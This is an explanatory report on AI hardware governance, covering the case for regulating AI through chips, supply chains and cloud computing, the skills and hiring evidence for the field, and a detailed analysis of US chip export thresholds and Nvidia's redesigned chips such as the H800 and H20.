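# Skills needed for AI hardware governance: chip architecture, hardware security, semiconductor supply chains and cloud computing

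## What AI hardware governance is and which disciplines it draws on

AI hardware governance, also called compute governance, means setting, checking and enforcing rules on AI through the chips, factories and data centres it depends on. "Compute" is the amount of calculation an AI system uses or has available. People in the field usually count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. An AI chip is a processor specialised for training, the long computation that produces a model from data, and for inference, which is running the finished model. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) built for data centres, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are the best-known alternative.

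Governments already make rules of this kind. Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China. These controls require a government licence to send listed goods or technology abroad. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. Proposals go much further. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) catalogues 20 mechanisms, from cloud billing records to chips that stop working unless a regulator renews their licence. Writing and enforcing such rules takes some engineering knowledge as well as law and policy. It is much less settled how much engineering knowledge is needed, of which kinds, and whether policy people need it themselves or can rely on engineers.

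### Why attach rules to hardware

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for governing AI through compute. It compares compute with the other things an AI developer needs: data, algorithms and skilled people. Data and algorithms are information, so once they are published anyone can copy them at almost no cost. The same is true of finished models. The weights of the leading open models (the numbers that training produces) take up around a terabyte (Barnett, *The Closing Window*, 2026), which fits on a drive from an ordinary electronics shop. A chip, by contrast, can do only so much work at once, so capacity that one customer is using is unavailable to everyone else, and whoever holds the chip can disconnect it.

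Large collections of chips are also hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling and networking. Sites that large need permits and a grid connection, and most are probably visible in satellite images, though an owner could build one underground.

Chips are also countable, even by outsiders. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, uses earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' notes and press coverage to put the world's stock of AI chips at more than 15 million "H100-equivalents". This unit converts other chips into H100s by their highest rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic, so, as Epoch AI warns, it only roughly tracks how useful a chip is for a given job.

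The supply of AI chips is also concentrated in a few firms. Epoch AI estimates that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, and TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Chips designed by Nvidia provide most of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of that compute at the end of 2025. A government that can influence a dozen or so companies can therefore influence most of the supply. It can do this without affecting phones, cars or games consoles, because data-centre AI chips are a tiny share of all chips produced, which Sastry and colleagues estimate at roughly one in 400,000 in 2022.

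AI hardware governance matters only because frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time, needs many chips. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, while a single cluster of a few GPUs can run the trained model. This gap is the main reason most proposals focus on training. After a developer releases a model or a thief steals it, copies can run in places no regulator will find.

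### What weakens the case

The number of chips needed to reach a given capability keeps falling because researchers keep finding more efficient ways to train models. The rate is uncertain. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a historical gain of 2 to 6 times a year, while Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60 times. How long a hardware rule stays useful depends heavily on this rate. A training job that occupies 10,000 chips today would need about 370 of the same chips in three years if efficiency improved 3 times a year, or about three chips in two years if it improved 60 times a year.

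Sastry and colleagues accept that efficiency gains make any fixed level of capability cheaper, but they note that these gains also help the companies with the most chips, so the best model at any given time will probably still come from a very large cluster. Where the danger comes from a model being ahead of everyone else's defences, hardware rules remain effective for as long as larger clusters produce better models. They are harder to rely on where the danger comes from a fixed capability, such as competent help with a biological weapon, because each year of progress puts it within reach of smaller and less visible clusters. In the interview *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, Heim, who co-led the 2024 paper, treats hardware governance largely as a way to gain time.

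Some dangerous models may not need a large cluster to train. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, allowed for this by setting a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained on biological sequences, compared with its general threshold of 10^26.

Thresholds on training compute also miss capability gained through inference. Developers can now improve a model's performance by letting it compute for longer on each question, and *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that this can reach frontier capability without additional training compute. Barnett's partial answer is that if a dangerous result takes a great deal of inference, it may be feasible only on large clusters that inspectors already watch. That seems right for today's heaviest uses, though efficiency gains could let smaller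 clusters do the same work.

The industry may not stay concentrated either. Controls give targeted countries a reason to smuggle chips now and to build their own supply chains later. The tools also have drawbacks even where they work. Sastry and colleagues list threats to privacy, leaks of commercial secrets and the concentration of power in whoever can switch the chips off. They also say that the more ambitious technical mechanisms remain unproven.

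### From a design to a rented job

The easiest way to see where each discipline fits is to follow a single product, such as Nvidia's H100 chip. Nvidia has since released faster chips, but the H100 has a long public record.

Chip architecture, the first step in making a chip, is the discipline of deciding what goes on the silicon. The H100's designers had to divide its 80 billion transistors among arithmetic units, nearby memory and the interconnect, the links that carry data between chips. The speed of these links limits how well many chips work as one. Regulators need architects to identify which measurable properties separate a chip fit for frontier training from one meant for video games. US export rules use Total Processing Performance (a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of those operations) and performance density (that figure divided by the chip's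 applicable area in square millimetres).

Nvidia then sends the design to TSMC, a foundry, which is a company that runs chip factories (fabs) to make other firms' designs. TSMC's machines print the circuits onto silicon wafers, each of which holds many copies of the chip, called dies. Epoch AI dates this step to roughly 16 weeks before the finished product ships. Specialists in semiconductor manufacturing can estimate how many AI chips a fab or a country could make in a year with its existing machines by multiplying wafers per year, dies per wafer, and yield, which is the share of dies that work. Outsiders don't know any of these three numbers exactly.

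Packaging takes place about eight weeks before shipment and joins the logic die to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked memory that feeds the processor data far faster than ordinary memory could. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM. TSMC mounts the die and the memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, in a process called CoWoS. Supply-chain analysts ask which of these inputs is scarcest, because a control on that input would limit output most. The scarcest input changes over time. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging was the main constraint from late 2024 to early 2025, and memory became the main constraint as TSMC expanded. The four largest US designers of AI chips used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge logic wafers in those two years, so they could get more by outbidding phone makers.

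Next, server makers mount the chips in machines (Nvidia's own DGX H100 holds eight), and the machines receive their firmware, the low-level software stored in a device that starts and controls its hardware. Governance at this stage draws on hardware security and cryptography. Hardware security deals with attackers who have physical access to a device, probes and plenty of time. It is needed to judge whether a chip's owner could remove a monitoring feature or make it give false results. Cryptography supplies the keys, signatures and proofs, and is needed to work out whether an inspector can confirm one fact about a computation, such as its size, without learning anything else.

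In remote attestation, a device cryptographically signs a statement of its identity and the software it is running, which a distant party can then check. Confidential computing means running a job in a protected part of the hardware that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. A hardware-enabled mechanism is any feature of a chip or server that helps verify or enforce a rule about its use.

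If the server is going abroad, the exporter may need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. BIS then needs to know whether the buyer named on the licence still has the machine. Supply-chain analysts check customs data, company registers and the behaviour of resellers. Network engineers have also proposed ping-based location verification, which times a chip's signed replies to servers at known places. Because no signal travels faster than light, the reply time puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from each of those servers.

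Once chips are installed in a data centre, governing them also draws on cybersecurity, the protection of networks, software and records from intruders and insiders. For example, if a regulator relies on the operator's usage logs, someone has to establish whether the operator could falsify them. Someone also has to establish whether a foreign intelligence service could gain access to a remote off-switch, if the chips have one.

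Finally, cloud companies rent chips to AI developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their compute from cloud companies. Those companies are therefore a natural place for a know-your-customer rule, which requires a provider to establish who its customers are before or while serving them. Because companies can rent compute, ownership figures also don't show all the compute they can use. Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI compute, for example, leaves out smuggled chips and any capacity those companies rent abroad.

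Cloud providers generally do not look at what their customers compute, but Heim explains in the interview that they know how many chips a customer used and for how many hours, because they bill on that basis. Using those billing records to estimate training compute for regulatory purposes takes several disciplines. Training compute is the number of chips, times the seconds they ran, times their rated speed, times the fraction of that speed the job achieved. Sastry and colleagues use a rated speed of 990 trillion operations per second for an H100 and assume that the job achieves 30% of it. At that rate, 10^26 FLOP takes about 94 million chip-hours, or 40,000 chips running for a little over three months.

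The rated speed comes from chip architecture. The 30% comes from machine learning, the study of how models learn from data and what their training requires. That figure is uncertain, and at 45% the same bill would correspond to 50% more training. Machine learning specialists also have to judge whether the job was training at all and whether 10^26 is a sensible threshold. Specialists in cloud and distributed systems, who study how to run one task across many machines, have to judge whether the customer could have divided the work among several providers and kept every bill small. Their judgement depends partly on how well distributed training, the training of one model on many chips in one building or across several sites, works between distant sites. It is routine within a building.

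### Four tasks

AI hardware governance involves four tasks: writing a rule, estimating its effect, checking compliance and enforcing it. A discipline can matter a great deal for one task and hardly at all for another.

Writing a limit on chip exports means choosing a technical property and a threshold for it, and wording the rule so that a manufacturer's lawyers and engineers cannot easily get around it. Estimating the limit's effect means working out how much compute buyers would lose, what they would buy, make or rent instead, and what exporters would lose. Checking compliance means finding out where the chips went and, under some rules, what they are computing. Enforcement covers refusing licences, fining and prosecuting violators, closing cloud accounts and, in some proposals, making chips slow down or stop when their authorisation lapses.

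Other writers divide the subject differently. Ansari sorts mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement, while Sastry and colleagues use visibility, allocation (steering who gets compute, and for what) and enforcement. These schemes suit a catalogue of tools, but they leave less room for the drafting and forecasting needed before a tool is useful. That work might account for a good part of the demand for technical skill.

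### How to tell whether a skill is useful

*AI hardware*, a career review by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists nearly all the disciplines above as relevant skills. Ansari complains that policy researchers, lawyers and political scientists have written almost all of the literature on hardware mechanisms without engaging with the technology in detail. This is his judgement as a reader, and he does not present a count of authors. Even if he is right, a shortage of engineers among the authors does not prove that the work suffered.

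A better test of a skill's usefulness is whether people without it would be unable to do a task, or would make mistakes that people with the skill would avoid. The test should also cover how much someone needs to know, since knowing which question to ask an engineer may be enough. It applies to teams as well as individuals. A regulator may need a cryptographer on call without needing every official to understand digital signatures.

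No single kind of evidence settles which skills the field needs. Job advertisements and practitioners' advice show what employers believe they need, but employers can be wrong or ask for credentials out of habit. The history of chip rules is closer to a real test, because companies responded to the exact wording and the results are public, although a rule can fail for political reasons that no engineer could have fixed. Production estimates and smuggling investigations show how analysts work, and later disclosures occasionally show how accurate they were. Design studies and laboratory attacks on chips can establish that a mechanism is breakable, but they are much weaker evidence that one is safe. Measurements of network delay directly test claims about chip location, though usually with cooperative machines. The record of cloud rules and agency staffing helps show whether governments that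 needed technical people managed to hire them and gave them any decisions to make.

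## What practitioners and employers say they need

Erich Grunewald makes the clearest case for deep engineering knowledge in his 2023 review of AI hardware careers for 80,000 Hours. He lists eight promising kinds of knowledge: chip design, chip manufacturing and supply, hardware security, cybersecurity, cryptography, machine learning, distributed computing and cloud computing. He thinks it especially valuable to know policy as well, but doesn't require it. He writes that governance researchers can learn some hardware knowledge on the job, but that the expertise the field most needs takes "some years of studying or working with hardware".

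Part of Grunewald's reasoning is that some aspects of hardware have no expert among the people working to reduce existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster), so a single person who knew them could add a lot. This supports covering every speciality but implies little about how many people the field should hire. Researchers told Grunewald that the need for hardware expertise was strong, but he says he could not tell whether the field needed many more experts or only a few, or whether the need would last five years.

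He wrote the review as a contractor while working on compute governance at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, according to IAPS's *How Expertise in AI hardware Can Help with AI Governance*. He therefore knew the work first-hand, but he also had a stake in the answer because his employer recruits people to do it.

### How many people do the work

Grunewald estimated that the equivalent of 3 to 12 full-time people were forecasting AI progress with a focus on hardware in mid-2023, and that another 10 to 20 were working on other compute governance projects. He asked around, counted the people he knew of, and allowed for some uncertainty at the upper end. He included only people whose work focused on existential risk, which excludes most of the engineers who review export licences, the security staff of chip companies and academic cryptographers, though their work may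 matter just as much to a hardware rule.

Those figures are out of date, and the closest replacement covers all of AI safety, with no separate figure for hardware governance. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the field has about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy, up from about 300 and 100 in 2022. The figure for each organisation is an intuitive guess based on staff pages, LinkedIn and published work. Readers found that one organisation was listed twice. Another reader argued from the pattern of past revisions that the true total could be 50 to 100% higher.

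Attendance at one workshop is a rough sign that the field has grown. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a meeting of about 40 people in Berkeley on verification, or ways to check what a data centre is computing without exposing its secrets. That is more than Grunewald's upper estimate of the number of people working on all of compute governance outside forecasting, and verification is only one branch of the subject. But some of the 40 came on behalf of companies and universities and may spend little time on verification, and the post still calls the field "tiny".

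The author also asks for much more specialised people than Grunewald did, including silicon photonics experts, analog engineers, data-centre network engineers and people who build hardware for high-frequency trading. The post is a recruitment appeal, but the list follows from the design the workshop discussed. A data-centre operator would declare what its chips were doing, and an inspector would check the declaration with devices outside the chips, such as taps on the network cables. For a trial version, a network card with its own processor is easier to experiment with, but a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, has better security properties. A policy researcher could learn about this trade-off from a briefing, but building the tap and finding out whether it leaks data would take an engineer who had worked with such parts.

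### Questions that are hard to contract out

Sam Clarke's interviews from 2023 suggest a limit to hiring specialists by the day, which might otherwise suit a field that needs only a few of them. Clarke spoke to a small number of people who were hiring for AI governance at research organisations, think tanks and AI companies and, about technical work, to two people with relevant expertise. This evidence is old and limited, but little has replaced it. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 review of published material on hiring, describes Clarke's account as by far the most comprehensive public one on governance jobs and finds almost no current information on what governance organisations need.

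Clarke reported that outside contractors could do some of the technical work, but that researchers who could handle poorly scoped questions were especially scarce. One of his examples was how good decentralised AI training will get. To answer that, someone first has to decide what "good" means. An official worried about hidden training runs needs to know how many small sites a developer could combine, and how much slower and more expensive that would be than using a single large site. An official writing a reporting rule for cloud companies may only need to know how large a run could be before it would appear in at least one provider's records. These questions require different measurements. A contractor will usually answer the question as written in the contract, so whoever writes the contract must already have a fair grasp of both the networks and the rule.

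The claim of scarcity seems to rest mainly on Clarke's two conversations about technical work. The think tanks he interviewed asked for less specialist knowledge. They wanted people who knew enough science or engineering to learn quickly about semiconductors, fabs or alternative kinds of chip when a policy question required it.

### Less depth than people assume

By 2026, 80,000 Hours, which also published Grunewald's review, was telling readers that many jobs need only modest technical credentials. In *Technical governance*, a career review based on a longer investigation, it says people tend to overestimate the expertise required. A bachelor's degree in computer science or a master's in machine learning often counts for a lot in Washington. Being able to explain a technical idea to a non-expert, such as what a compute threshold means in practice, often matters more than working at the research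 frontier. The review's opening example of why governments need such people is an Nvidia chip redesigned to fall just under a US export limit.

Most of the conflict with Grunewald arises because the reviews cover different jobs. If a legislator asks how much compute a model took to train, for example, the adviser needs to know that any estimate is uncertain, because it depends on what share of the chips' rated speed the training run achieved. Working out that share for a particular cluster requires experience with large training runs, but the adviser doesn't need that experience if they can ask someone who has it.

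The two reviews also agree more than their summaries suggest. 80,000 Hours names hardware and information security as areas where deep expertise is unusually valuable for governance. Grunewald accepted that an education in computer hardware might by itself give someone a significant advantage at the start of a career in Washington. They still differ over whether specialists or people who can move between technical and policy conversations are scarcer. There may well be more jobs for the second group, but the quality of their advice on hard hardware questions is limited by the answers they get from specialists.

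Broader surveys do not report a shortage of people with hardware skills. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) lists the people whom the heads of 38 organisations found hardest to hire: chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know the AI safety field. Barnes concludes that newcomers do not need ten years' experience or a niche skill. John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 for MATS Research, which runs a fellowship for AI safety researchers. In governance, he found that the main shortage was of people with both policy knowledge and direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies exist or how Congress differs from the executive branch.

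These results are weak evidence against a shortage of hardware specialists. Probably only a few of Barnes's 38 organisations do hardware work, so even a severe shortage at those few would not appear in a list of common complaints. Teichman did fewer governance interviews than technical ones. Still, his finding suggests that a chip engineer who moves into policy without knowing how agencies make rules will struggle to be useful.

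### What job advertisements ask for

Employers suffer if they get a job advertisement wrong, so advertisements are better evidence of demand than interview answers. The largest collection comes from 80,000 Hours' job board. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* analyses the AI safety and security roles posted there from March 2023 to March 2026. Research skills were among the main requirements in 43% of those roles, policy in 24%, software engineering in 21% and information security in 19%. The most common pairing was research and policy, at 11%.

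Employers differed in the skills they sought. At the large AI companies, 49% of postings called for information security. At the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced AI, 54% of 215 postings called for research, 39% for policy and 33% for software engineering. At other public institutions, only 12% called for software engineering. The board has no label for hardware. A job in chip security would appear under information security, research or "other", so the data cannot show how many hardware jobs there were or whether the number grew.

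80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) found that most AI roles on its job board were for people with one to nine years' experience. Employers often told the organisation that they would love to hire people with decades of experience, but they may not advertise those jobs publicly. If so, the job board understates demand for the sort of expert Grunewald described.

Individual job notices are more informative about hardware. The notices discussed here are a convenience sample from three web searches in late 2026, and some come from sites that repost employers' advertisements. They therefore illustrate what employers ask for but cannot show how common each request is.

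IAPS advertised in 2025 for *Researchers / Senior Researchers* to study chip smuggling, China's efforts to make its own AI chips, and hardware-enabled mechanisms. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, advertised in 2026 for a *Technical Governance Researcher*. The research organisation RAND sought junior residents in AI security, and two other RAND notices, *Visiting AI Security Resident* and *Research Lead, AI Security Policy*, were for more senior roles.

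In government, the Department of Commerce wanted general engineers to keep export controls on "a sound technical foundation", and listed ten branches of engineering they might draw on, from nuclear to biomedical. For one such post at GS-13, a fairly senior federal pay grade, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Engineer* (2026) typically required a year of specialised experience at the grade below. The closest match to AI hardware was the Bureau's *Computer Engineer (Cybersecurity) Job in Washington, DC* (2026), a notice for two posts.

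| Employer and post | Discipline | Degree and experience |
|---|---|---|
| IAPS, compute policy researcher | For technical applicants, preferably semiconductors, AI chip design or secure computing infrastructure; policy and investigative work also count | No degree named; at least 1 year's experience, or 5 for senior posts |
| MIRI, *Technical Governance Researcher* | Chip manufacturing and compute governance, or policy, or general AI safety research | No formal degree requirement; experience or familiarity with at least one of these areas preferred |
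| RAND, junior AI security resident | Security; familiarity with AI chips and data-centre design also listed | Bachelor's degree in computing, engineering, mathematics, physics or a similar field |
| RAND, visiting AI security resident | As for junior residents | A PhD is one way to meet the minimum |
| RAND, research lead | Security, software, firmware or hardware engineering | A PhD is one way to meet the minimum at specialist level |
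| Bureau of Industry and Security, general engineer | Engineering, applied to export controls on sensitive technologies | Typically 1 year of specialised experience at the grade below |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, computer engineer | One or more of telecommunications, advanced computers, networking, encryption and related fields | Federal grades 12 to 13; open to "status candidates", mostly current and former federal staff |

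None of these employers requires chip design experience. They treat hardware as one acceptable background among several, or as a useful extra. This could be because their team members fill one another's gaps, or just as easily because they want a chip designer but doubt that one will apply, and the job notices don't show which.

The people an employer has hired are a useful check on what it says it needs. IAPS's *Compute Policy* page lists a specialist in location verification with degrees in computer science and data science, a former policy adviser at BIS, and Grunewald, a former programmer with a bachelor's degree in computer engineering. They have good general training in computing or government, which suggests that at least some research on chip policy does not require a career in the chip industry.

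Job notices from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) are good evidence that running export controls takes engineers, but much weaker evidence of demand for AI chip specialists in particular. In 2023 Grunewald was unsure whether governments were ready to hire AI hardware experts directly. Three years later BIS was recruiting several general engineers under direct-hire authority, which lets an agency skip the usual competitive rating and ranking of applicants. According to the Department of Commerce, engineers at GS-15 process licence applications, decide how the rules classify particular products, and answer the most complex questions from industry and other agencies. But BIS controls many goods besides chips, and one electronics engineer's post was in its division for maritime, missile and aerospace goods.

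BIS also needs people who can investigate. Its *General Engineer Job in Washington, DC* (2026) and *Criminal Investigator Job in Washington, DC* (2026) offered the same pay range, $143,913 to $187,093.

Industry pays much more for hardware skills. A job notice on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* listed a salary of $230,000 to $385,000 for an engineer to secure OpenAI's own AI hardware, from the silicon to the data centre. The bottom of that range is above the $220,000 maximum for a senior researcher at IAPS. Think tanks and agencies may ask for less hardware experience than they would like because they cannot afford more. *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), an Institute for Law & AI interview study of the expertise available for AI security crises, finds that most of this expertise in the United States is outside government. It describes the government's AI teams as typically small,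 overextended and short of interdisciplinary depth.

These sources are closely connected, so there is less independent evidence than there appears to be. 80,000 Hours published both career reviews, ran the survey behind Barnes's article and supplied the job-board data. One person wrote both the analysis of 3,654 postings and the 2026 review of hiring evidence, and warns in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that the review relies heavily on a few people and organisations. Heim, who advocates compute governance, commented on drafts of the 80,000 Hours review of technical governance. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving supports both 80,000 Hours and MATS. Organisations that exist to recruit or advise applicants have some reason to see shortages, though people in a close community can still be right about what it lacks.

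None of these studies tested whether better-trained staff produced better results. When a reader asked how well an earlier MATS report on talent needs had held up, MATS Research replied that nobody had specifically assessed it.

### Ways into the field

How long it takes to enter the field depends mostly on a person's existing training and experience. Grunewald suggests that people with hardware expertise apply for research or policy fellowships, and he notes that some move straight into senior policy roles, especially if they have worked on AI governance before. They can also keep their industry jobs and advise policy researchers on the side, which may be the easiest way to fill a narrow gap in expertise. He advises graduates in a relevant subject to consider working first for Nvidia or another chip company. Someone with no background would typically need a bachelor's degree in computer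 engineering to work in the industry, and perhaps a master's. Together with some years of work, this would take well over five years, and Grunewald is unsure that hardware is the right choice for them.

Other routes are much quicker. Several of the leaders in Barnes's survey thought a short course or fellowship could be enough preparation for someone who is talented or has one to three years' experience in a relevant skill, except in technical AI research. 80,000 Hours reports that a single widely read analysis of a subject such as compute or hardware can establish someone as a credible voice in policy. These routes suit advisers better than specialists, because a few months is enough for an engineer to learn how policy works, or for a policy researcher to learn what to ask, but not for anyone to learn to design a secure chip.

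Fellowships are the usual entry point, and there are many more places in technical research than in policy. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026, although many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. It identifies 15 to 20 governance and policy fellowships, whose graduates number in the mid-hundreds each year. At least a few of these fellowships left places empty despite plenty of applications, perhaps because too few applicants met the basic requirements. None of the figures counts people with hardware training separately.

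Researchers who want to start their own hardware projects depend on an even smaller group, the grantmakers who work on AI safety. The same review cites an estimate of 30 to 60 of them worldwide, who leave promising opportunities unfunded for lack of time. Adding hardware experts to this group would help only up to a point, since Grunewald expects hardware knowledge to have more steeply diminishing returns in grantmaking than in hardware research.

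Some US government posts require citizenship as well as technical skill, and many in defence and intelligence also require a security clearance, which takes time to get. Officials need to know how agencies reach decisions, and much of this is hard to learn from reading, so the employers who spoke to MATS Research recommended placing fellows directly in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks.

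## Chip architecture: the record of US export thresholds

US export rules write engineering limits for chips into law. Nvidia has responded with new products since October 2022 and publishes their specifications, so anyone can compare each chip with each limit. 80,000 Hours treats Nvidia's first redesign as a sign that policy needs more technical people. That follows only if officials missed something that better-advised officials would have noticed and been free to fix.

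### October 2022: arithmetic speed and interconnect

The first rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), covered a chip only if it met two conditions. The chip had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, across all its inputs and outputs except those to memory. Its processing speed multiplied by the bit length of its operations, which BIS later named Total Processing Performance (TPP), also had to be at least 4,800.

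Multiplying by bit length stops a manufacturer from gaining an advantage by choosing which precision to report. Chips usually work about twice as fast on numbers half as long, so 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 600 trillion at 8 bits both give a TPP of 4,800. If the results differ, the highest one counts. BIS takes the speeds from the manufacturer's manuals and brochures, so TPP is easy to calculate, but readers can use the wrong figure. Nvidia's headline figure for the H100 is 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which assumes data in which half the numbers are zero. The rule counts "dense" arithmetic, which doesn't rely on those zeros, and the H100's dense speed is about 989 trillion. Its TPP is therefore 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Using the headline figure would double that result.

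The older A100 performs 312 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 4,992. Its links to other chips run at 600 gigabytes per second. Both limits are at or just below these figures. This is consistent with *Public Briefing on Bureau of Industry and Security’s (BIS) rule* (Kendler, 2022), in which Thea Kendler, then a senior BIS official, told companies that the measures applied only to the most advanced chips in existence at the time.

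Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the 16-bit speed of the A100 and H100 but had links of 400 gigabytes per second. The rule counts all inputs and outputs, so adding the connection to the server's main processor brings the A800 to about 464 gigabytes per second and the H800 to about 528, both below the limit of 600. Nvidia also cut the H800's speed in 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulation but hardly at all for AI.

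Slower links can slow training because chips training one model must constantly exchange results. If each chip has to send 10 gigabytes to its neighbours at every step, an H100 needs about 22 milliseconds at 450 gigabytes per second in each direction, and an H800 needs 50 milliseconds at 200 gigabytes per second. If the chips sit idle during the transfer, each step takes about 28 milliseconds longer on the H800. If engineers rearrange the job so that the chips calculate while the data moves, the delay may almost disappear.

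The Chinese company DeepSeek did something like this when it trained its V3 model on H800s. In testimony to the House science committee, Gregory Allen cited DeepSeek's figure of 2,788,000 chip-hours for the model, or about 58 days on 2,000 chips. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) say in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that DeepSeek made up for the slower links by improving how it divided the work among the chips. There is no matching run on H100s, so nobody outside the company can say how much the restriction hindered it. But the H800 was good enough to train a competitive model, and a limit on interconnect alone had not kept such chips out of China.

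### October 2023: TPP and performance density

BIS dropped the interconnect condition a year later. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, CSET, points out that this was the very parameter around which Nvidia had designed its Chinese versions. BIS kept the limit of 4,800 and added limits on performance density, or TPP per square millimetre. A data-centre chip now needed a licence if it crossed any of these lines:

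- **Upper tier (3A090.a):** a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92.
- **Lower tier (3A090.b):** a TPP from 2,400 to just under 4,800 with a density from 1.6 to just under 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 to just under 5.92.

The density thresholds are meant to keep buyers from getting around a limit on speed by buying more, slower chips. If Nvidia cut the H100 design into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, which is under 4,800. Each would also have a quarter of the area, so the density would stay at 19.4 and all four would need a licence. Only dies with non-planar transistors count towards the area, so a designer can't lower the density by adding silicon with older, planar transistors.

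Administration officials said the density threshold would cover the A800 and H800, according to the trade publication Export Compliance Daily. But both chips already had a TPP above 4,800, so removing the interconnect condition was enough on its own to cover them.

Nvidia then designed the H20, which performs about 148 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second. Its TPP is 148 × 16, or 2,368, and its die is about 814 mm², which gives a density of 2.9. The TPP is far below the upper tier's threshold of 4,800, and the density is too low for that tier's other test. In the lower tier, the TPP is just over 1% below the 2,400 threshold, and the density is about 9% below the 3.2 threshold. The H20 therefore needed no licence under any of the four tests.

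Nvidia's smaller L20 and L2 avoided the controls by falling below other thresholds. The L20 has a TPP of about 1,910 and a density of about 3.1, just below the 3.2 threshold. The L2 is denser, but its TPP of about 1,540 is just below the 1,600 threshold. With three products this close to three different thresholds, Nvidia's engineers were clearly designing chips to stay within the rule's limits.

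The table applies both rules to Nvidia's published specifications, including those of the H200, which came out later. The link speeds exclude the connection to the server's main processor.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Chip-to-chip links (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Meets 2022 criteria? | Meets 2023 criteria? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| A100, 80 GB | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,039 | Yes | Yes |
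| A800, 80 GB | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,039 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 | No | No |
| H200 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 | Yes | Yes |

The 2023 rule also covered chips that had little to do with frontier AI. Gaming cards have fast arithmetic but slow links to one another, so the earlier interconnect condition had exempted them. The 2023 rule dropped that condition, so Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card, with a TPP of about 5,300, needed a licence for China. Nvidia released a slower version, the 4090D, with a TPP of about 4,700. Its density of around 7.7 is well over the limit, but the density limits apply only to chips "designed or marketed" for data centres, and Nvidia sells the 4090D to gamers.

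CSET's *A Growing Yard* found that, as another side effect, the thresholds cover some general-purpose processors (CPUs). BIS had not listed CPUs among the kinds of chip it meant to control, and CPU makers don't often publish the speed figure needed for the test.

### Why the H20 is good at generating text

The H20 has 15% of the H100's TPP but more memory and faster access to it. This matters because of how a language model answers a question. The chip first processes the whole prompt at once (prefill), then produces the answer one token, a word or part of a word, at a time (decoding). For each new token, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory again, but it does only about two operations with each weight.

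A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, has 70 gigabytes of weights. An H100 reads memory at 3,350 gigabytes per second, so it takes 21 milliseconds to read the weights once, which limits it to about 48 tokens per second. An H20 reads at 4,000 gigabytes per second, which gives 17.5 milliseconds and about 57 tokens per second. The H20's arithmetic units are slow, but this hardly matters because they need less than half a millisecond per token. The H20 therefore serves a single user about 19% faster than the H100.

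The H20's advantage shrinks when a company serves many users at once, because the chip can read the weights once to produce a token for every user, while the arithmetic grows with each user. On these figures, arithmetic becomes the H20's bottleneck at about 37 simultaneous users, and the H100 overtakes it at about 44. These estimates leave out each conversation's history, which the chip must read from memory separately for every user, so memory bandwidth matters more when conversations are long. The H20 also has 96 gigabytes of memory, against the usual 80 on an H100 (Gupta, 2024). With the 70-gigabyte model loaded, the H20 has 26 gigabytes left for conversations and the H100 has 10.

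The H100 is still much faster than the H20 for prefill and most training, with about 6.7 times the arithmetic speed. But the H20 can also train models. Gupta reports that Tencent used H20s to train a large language model that it released openly.

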